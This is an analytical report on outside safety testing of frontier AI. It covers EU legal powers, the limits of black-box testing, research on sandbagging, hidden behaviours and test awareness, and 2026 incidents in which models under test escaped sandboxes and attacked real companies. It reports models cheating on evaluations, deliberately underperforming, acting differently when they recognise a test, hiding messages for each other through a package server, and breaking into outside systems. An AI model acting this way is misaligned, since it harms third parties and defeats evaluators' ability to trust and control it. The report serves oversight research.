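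Without a law behind it, though, a gatekeeper has only the power the company gives it. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies could choose very few partners, or leave out the more critical ones. The Stanford scholars' 2023 letter left a similar gap. Even a gatekeeper with legal powers would need money and staff to judge applications, and someone would have to decide how deep the access should go. Harrington and Vermeulen found that some research needs internal data and documents that no developer provided at the time.

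### Europe's power to test a model

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to test a general-purpose AI model without the developer's agreement. The Office may do this when the information it has requested doesn't settle whether a developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. It must first consult a board of the member states' representatives, and it may begin by discussing the company's own tests and safeguards.

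Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, the European Commission specifies in a decision what the developer must provide and by when. It can require the weights, the source code, the machines that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also require every level of access that the developer's employees have.

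The Commission can also order the developer to stop logging the test sessions if this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Private evaluators usually have to rely on the developer's promise not to log their sessions. The Commission can back its order with penalties, but it would still need some way to check that the developer had obeyed.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, either from an open call or from the scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert has shared ownership or staff with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object, but unlike a country facing a nuclear inspection, it has no right to approve the individuals. The Commission can end an appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

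Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers that refuse access face fines. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps these fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same ceiling for companies that ignore the Act's transparency rules. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the cap is 3%, or about 11 days of sales. A company might well pay that to avoid a test it expected to fail.

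The Commission's power over the market is probably the stronger threat. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The July rules also let the Commission take urgent measures to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage.

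So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Mondaq article reports that one set covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. If the answers fall short, the AI Office can move on to testing the model.

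Article 92 lets the Commission test a model but doesn't require it to, so a developer could release several models without an official test. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies offer in the EU. It is less clear how far the Commission's testing power covers models used only by a company's own staff.

### Duties to bring in an outsider

A law can also make the developer hire an evaluator. The EU's code of practice does something like this. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip the evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Otherwise, evaluators must get adequate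 access, which may include activations, gradients, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The second exception may be generous to companies. NPR's sources say only a few dozen organisations do this work, often with two weeks' notice or less. A company that offered unattractive terms at the last minute could probably find that nobody was available. The AI Office can ask what efforts the company made, and its August requests suggest it is interested.

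Companies also choose whether to sign the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta has not signed, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Because signing is voluntary, NPR could report that the EU recommends outside evaluation but does not require it.

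Illinois has taken a different approach in a measure called SB 315. Under the provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance".

The Illinois audit checks whether the company follows the measure's rules, including its duty to publish a framework, so an auditor could complete it without testing a model. The developer also hires the auditor, and experiments in other fields suggest that who appoints an auditor can affect the report. Even so, a company that refused any audit would be breaking a duty, whereas today it can decline a request.

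The table also includes the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

| | Who tests or audits | Who chooses them | What the developer provides | If it refuses | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or outside experts | Commission | Whatever the decision specifies, up to employee-level access | Fines; possible limits on selling the model | In force |
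| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Qualified independent evaluators | Developer | Adequate access, which may include internals | It loses the code as a way to show compliance with the Act | In force for signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent third party | Developer | Evidence of compliance | Breach of the state's rules | Accounts differ |
| White House accord | External auditor or evaluator | Developer | Not specified | No legal penalty | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December |

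Charnock and colleagues list Illinois's SB 315 among regulatory requirements, while NPR reported in the autumn that no law mandated third-party evaluation. The two accounts may be compatible if NPR meant tests of models, not audits of compliance.

### A pledge and a proposed law

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies did not specify what their external auditors may see or publish, or what happens if an auditor and a company disagree. A company could therefore keep its promise with a shallow review. The companies' own safety policies have similar gaps. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

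Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing legislation that would require frontier companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their labs. The law would also let the government block risky training. Amodei has already committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators, so the law would extend this commitment to its rivals and make it harder for Anthropic to back out.

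David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic would find these duties easier to meet than a smaller company that had never hosted an evaluator. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the duties only to companies with the most capable models. They would also have to decide who appoints the evaluators, because a duty to host them would achieve much less if the company could pick a friendly team.

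### Why government institutes still need permission

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but they rely largely on agreements with developers. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that British and American policy encouraged outside testing without making companies provide access. The US government had used an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers share safety test results. That requirement lasted little more than a year, until President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

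Agreements can still work well. In May 2026 The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that, apart from selected companies, only the British institute had been able to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly. The European Commission, whose enforcement powers had not yet begun, had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

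Supporters of consent can fairly point out that the British institute, which has no power to demand access, got it before the European Commission, a regulator representing 27 countries. But the Commission was also relying on goodwill. One company offered it a model while another was still in talks, and before August the Commission could do little about the difference. The British institute could be in the same position if a developer lost interest in working with it.

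### Objections about secrecy, expertise and capture

A regulator with access to the weights of several leading models would be an attractive target for spies. When OpenAI made its offer in May, a reporter asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing, and Regnier gave no details. The July rules require outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before it appoints them. The rules don't specify how the Commission would protect a copy of the weights. The Commission could avoid much of this risk by testing on the developer's machines or in an enclave, both of which the rules seem to allow.

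When researchers test a model uninvited and publish a jailbreak, they can help attackers. The 90-day wait before publication gives the company time to respond, but some flaws in a model may be harder to fix than an ordinary software bug. Researchers may therefore need to publish the finding without the exact prompt. Withholding the finding entirely is also risky, because an attacker may already know the jailbreak.

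Official testers would come from the same small pool of experts as embedded evaluators, so they would raise the same doubts about independence. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it gets some computing power free from AI companies and shares a building with some of their staff. Under the EU rules, the Commission must consider contracts and shared staff, but neither automatically disqualifies an expert. This is a sensible compromise while the field is so small. Governments can also train their own testers, as Britain has done.

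Officials can come under pressure too. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. Before August, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission in a letter to use its AI powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

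Regulators might give way, and a regulator that never uses Article 92 would provide little more than reassurance. The best response is not to depend on regulators alone. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that no single organisation, including a government safety institute, should do all the outside research. A university team with a safe harbour could test a model that officials had decided not to investigate, and publish results that the regulator would have to answer.

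### What uninvited testers cannot reach

A team testing without the developer's consent would see only the released product. If the model refused a request, the team often couldn't tell whether the refusal came from the model itself, a separate filter or the chat page. The developer might also change the model halfway through the study, which would make the results hard to repeat. The team also wouldn't have a version without safeguards for comparison.

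A company's promise also can't protect a researcher from criminal law. In some places it is illegal to make a model produce certain images, even to show that it can. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidance for such tests and, where appropriate, offer their own safe harbours.

Uninvited testers also cannot access checkpoints, training data or the systems that monitor a company's internal agents. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so even the best safe harbour would not have helped an outsider find the problem first.

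## Does deeper access find what shallower access misses?

Someone who tests a released model without permission has only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read the answers. How much this limits them depends on coverage, the share of a model's risks that a test can detect. In early 2024 Casper and colleagues made the first full argument that black-box coverage is too low for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since tested parts of that argument in controlled experiments, with mixed results. Fine-tuning works very well for recovering abilities that training had hidden. Tools for reading a model's internals have so far done no better than well-designed prompts at finding a fault that nobody knew to look for.

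### The argument against testing from outside

Testers can't try every input, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of only 20 tokens. They have to pick the prompts they think matter, and they miss whatever didn't occur to them. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't guarantee that none does. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

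With white-box access, evaluators can use gradients to search systematically for attacks and fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. They may also find evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester could collect many conversations and find no pandering. A white-box tester could train classifiers to infer a user's politics from the model's activations. If none could, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, since a model that doesn't represent a user's politics can hardly adjust to them.

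They didn't claim that white-box methods always work better. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was immature, and some of the best attacks on language models were handwritten prompts. Researchers found several strong attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models, with full access, and then trying them on the closed ones. Outsiders can get part of the benefit of white-box access this way. Google had taken a very different view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code.

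### Counting rare behaviours

A black-box team that asks 1,000 times will probably miss an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts. The same arithmetic shows how many attempts the team would need. If it sends n independent prompts, and the behaviour appears with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

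If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, a team needs to send 29,956 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Dividing three by the rate gives a close estimate, in this case 30,000. By the same rule, a team that sends 1,000 prompts and never sees the behaviour can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. If customers then send a million such prompts a day, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses will appear about 100 times a day.

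Asking a model 30,000 short questions is feasible, but running 30,000 agent tasks is much harder because each may take an hour or more. A team running 100 one-hour tasks at a time, around the clock, would need 12.5 days, and a person or another model would still have to check the transcripts. If the checker missed half of the real cases, the team would need about 60,000 runs for the same 95%.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the kind of use that matters, and 30,000 rewordings of one question are not. A behaviour with a narrow trigger is even harder to find. If a model treats employees of one company differently from everybody else, and no tester ever poses as such an employee, the testers won't find the behaviour however many prompts they use.

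### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the claim about fine-tuning. They applied eight "unlearning" methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. These methods try to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology while leaving the rest intact. They saved copies at eight points during each method's training and added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

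They then ran 11 attacks on each model to bring the knowledge back. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by changing its weights or activations. A multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing scores about 25%, measured the result. These are the scores for the original model and for the best copies from three of the methods:

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
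|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After fine-tuning, the model treated with representation rerouting scored nearly as well as the original, though an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the method had removed almost all of the knowledge. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models often had trouble writing fluently, so developers would be unlikely to sell them.

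The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 models, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack from UK AISI that most of the research team couldn't see. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, but any new knowledge from them probably explains little of the gain. The team never used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and a single step raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

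It is less clear how an evaluator should use the higher number. Someone attacking the rerouted model through a chat page today would get 28%, so 66% greatly overstates their chances. Che and colleagues defend the higher figure as a safety margin, comparing it to testing a building under more load than it will ever carry. It also matters if the weights might leak or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. But a developer who planned only for the fine-tuned score would have to treat nearly every unlearning method as a failure, including ones that make an attacker's work harder.

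The success of milder tampering, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, correlated more closely with the success of prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues tried to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks, adding tampering results to the prompt results raised the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models were derived from one small model, and larger models may behave differently. Still, this is the clearest evidence that deeper access improves coverage. Evaluators could get much of the benefit without holding the weights, because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API or inside an enclave.

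### Searching for planted faults

Che and colleagues knew which ability they were looking for, but evaluators often don't know what to look for. Researchers study this harder problem with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 game led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to tell how much the fourth team's failure was due to access, method or luck.

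In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a more difficult game at UK AISI. Sandbagging means a model does worse on a test than it could. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

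The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two actual sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models on up to 16 worked examples. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

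The blue team failed to detect sandbagging reliably, even with probes. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms about honest models with odd habits, and the team couldn't tell which signals to trust. Fine-tuning was more useful, since a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But to judge whether a model could help with an attack, an evaluator needs to know its true ability more than its reasons for hiding it.

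Training worked only when the example came from the test on which the model was underperforming, so the evaluator has to know which ability to ask about and have at least one correct answer to show. Taylor and colleagues also warn that sandbagging their red team trained into a model may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. The blue team's small improvement can't all be credited to training access, because the team had also spent another 80 hours on the same five models.

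*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. The researchers built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a tendency to encourage emotional attachment. They replaced the human investigators with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool at a time. The agent ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden habit.

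With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs with a tool that had the model continue raw text outside the usual conversation format, 53.2% with one that had the model write the user's next message, and 51.6% with one that supplied the first words of the model's answer. In each case, an auxiliary model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

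On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9% success, against 40.2% for chat. On the models trained most strongly not to confess, they did three to four points worse than chat. A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered model admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

Two of the hidden habits show that the most useful tools depended on the habit. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest of these models to audit, the agent found the habit in one run of 16 with chat and in eight with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model. It found the habit in 14 runs with a stronger white-box tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and in 15 by supplying the first words of the model's answer.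 Another group gave nothing but praise to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Random prompting will rarely hit a trigger that narrow, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had one of these models write the user's side of the conversation, the model repeatedly invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the habit in 15 runs of 16.

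This counts against the view that seeing inside a model is always better. It's weaker evidence that internals are useless, because the investigating agent often misused the information it had. For models that cheat on programming tests, the concept-listing tool pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A skilled person might have made the connection. The hidden habits were also narrow additions to a single base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think faults that develop more diffusely may be harder to find. None of the tools involved retraining the model, the method that had worked best in the other two experiments.

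"Black-box" is a little misleading here too, because the three best techniques need more control over the conversation than an ordinary chat page gives. A developer could refuse to grant that control, even though it doesn't involve access to weights or activations. Evaluators negotiating for access might do well to ask for it first, because it is easy to provide and reveals little about how the developer built the model.

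### Models that recognise a test

In all these experiments, the auditors assumed that the model's behaviour during the audit was informative. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) questions this assumption because leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave better. Black-box testers can't easily correct for this, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

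Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether OpenAI's o3 behaves differently when it suspects a test by editing the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic's staff looked in Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised it was in a test. The model wrote about being in a test 0.8% of the time, but the internal signs appeared 6.5% of the time.

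Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that models always recognise tests and that this recognition materially affects every black-box result. It asks developers for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants a "steerable" version, whose activations evaluators can adjust so that it treats a test as real use. Anthropic has used such steering in its own safety tests, and Apollo Research thinks outside evaluators should have whatever the developer's own staff use.

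Steering has worked in at least one controlled case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a program handles, to its Python code in tests but not in normal use. Steering the model towards normal use reduced the habit. The habit is a harmless stand-in for good behaviour that appears only in tests, and a black-box evaluator couldn't have made this correction.

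The evidence on real models is less consistent. The same paper cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour on safety questions, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely mentioned being in a test, though the paper treats this as a lower bound on how often they recognised one.

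Apollo Research's assumption is stronger than these findings support. Recognition matters a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others, and an evaluator can't tell which case applies without editing the model's reasoning or adjusting its activations, neither of which is possible with ordinary black-box access. That is enough to justify asking for deeper access when testing how a model behaves. Deeper access matters less when testing what a model knows, since one worked example can undo the kind of underperformance that Taylor and colleagues studied.

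*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. The evaluator was Apollo Research, and the model was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Apollo had received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release and expected that better experiments would take significant time to develop.

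### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

Deeper access doesn't always make a measurement possible. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and non-public answers to its questions about OpenAI's systems. It still couldn't say how capable the model was (METR, 2026).

METR's usual measure is a time horizon. Its staff give a model software tasks, rate each by how long a skilled person would need, and estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such cases:

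| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly or may have found a quicker way, and the score doesn't show which. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated. Better tasks would help with these problems more than deeper access would.

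Some of the extra access proved useful. METR judged that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and METR had not produced itself. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

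Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What the company's own records add

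Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access to documents and internal results. No controlled experiment has compared audits with and without it, but METR's work gives some idea of its value. In METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. METR had limited means of checking whether those answers were true.

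METR had much more information at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

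Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR calculated 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, and said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. Access therefore made little difference to this number, but it made more difference to the explanation. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

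METR also changed its mind several times during those 11 weeks about what might slow Anthropic down. Few evaluations last long enough for that.

### Days, rate limits and silent changes

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the initial research and the author spot-checked it, and many evaluations are missing because nobody published how long they took. These are some of the entries:

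| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
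| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the 20 business days in the EU code of practice. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release.

By the sampling formula, the shorter periods reduce the chance of seeing rare behaviours. The team that runs 100 one-hour tasks at a time, around the clock, could finish 19,200 in eight days, which gives it an 85% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. In three days it could finish 7,200, which would give it about an even chance and leave no time to investigate what it saw.

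Deeper methods also need time. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or a week and a half of full-time work for four people, and had prepared its methods beforehand. An evaluator who has access to activations and gradients for three working days may learn less than one who has only a plain API for a month.

Technical problems also take up some of the evaluators' time. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "crushingly low" rate limits, which cap how many requests an evaluator can send in a given period. At ten requests a minute, 30,000 short questions would take 50 hours. Some interface bugs appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours, and very large models may take so long to answer that the connection times out. A developer may also add a new reasoning setting without warning, so that a test that worked the day before no longer measures the same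 thing.

A provider may silently switch to a weaker model when its servers are overloaded, or to a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save computing power. If this happens during a test, the score reflects a mixture of two models, and evaluators have few ways to detect the switch. One tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its API. Testing a fixed copy in an enclave would remove most of the doubt.

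Privileged access can also make a problem harder to find. Developers watch customers' accounts for misuse, and an attacker may try to avoid detection by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. A team whose accounts have special permissions can't find out whether the developer would catch this, because special treatment would undermine the test, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Testers with ordinary accounts and a promise that the company won't sue them are best placed to run it.

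## Do test environments contain the model and still show how it behaves?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all reported that models under test had acted against real outsiders. Testers can prevent this by closing the test environment more tightly, but that makes it less like the places where people will use the model.

### What a model sandbox is made of

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. It produces text on the developer's servers, and the harness runs any commands in that text inside the sandbox and sends back the results. Testers can therefore limit what the commands do, and the developer can stop the agent by cutting off the model's output.

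A sandbox starts with an isolated machine, usually a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on a larger one). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. Permissions control which files and accounts the agent can use, and network rules control which other machines it can contact. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let its agents download packages from an internal server.

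For cyber evaluations, testers give the agent targets to attack. UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. Logs of the agent's reasoning, commands and network traffic help contain it only if a person or a program reads them soon enough to stop the run.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security researcher who had GPT-5.6-Cyber try to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the researcher no longer considers a standard virtual machine strong enough to contain an agent with advanced hacking skills. Even adding a display to the machine gave the model more to attack.

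### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in an environment OpenAI ran itself. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses for customers. In its first statement, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" and said it allowed network access only for installing packages.

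OpenAI had tested this sandbox but had assumed that the package server would only supply packages. Agents used unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet. They also used the server to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working separately. Some then searched other companies' systems for the answers to their tasks.

An agent first reached the internet this way on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a package server outage in July didn't know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the server, but agents had found new ways out by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended connection, and the company linked the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

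OpenAI's monitors for models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in its investigation with hindsight.

The choice of tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the hidden answer but kept attacking because they had read online that the grader also checked how they found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this.

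Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model most responsible, built more isolated sandboxes and required monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately.

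### A partner's open connection

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

The environments belonged to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The prompts described them to Claude as a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they were connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out to reach it. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.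 An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the application was real.

None of the organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed. The logs were available all along, and Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly, or checked every path to the internet before starting.

The first search also missed some incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment built by the same partner. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

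Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The later assessment tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the record with the evidence edited. Making it clearer that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

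Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that models under test for two other Irregular customers, OpenAI and Meta, also got out of their test environments. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's own report gave no total, and the computer scientist Alan Woodward accused it of making several compromises sound like one.

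Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also added monitoring, but one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

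### An internet connection left open on purpose

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that this was to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also asked for the developers' cyber filters to be turned off. It wrongly assumed that agents would use the connection only for the task. It had accepted the risk of other uses with earlier models and did not reconsider that risk quickly enough.

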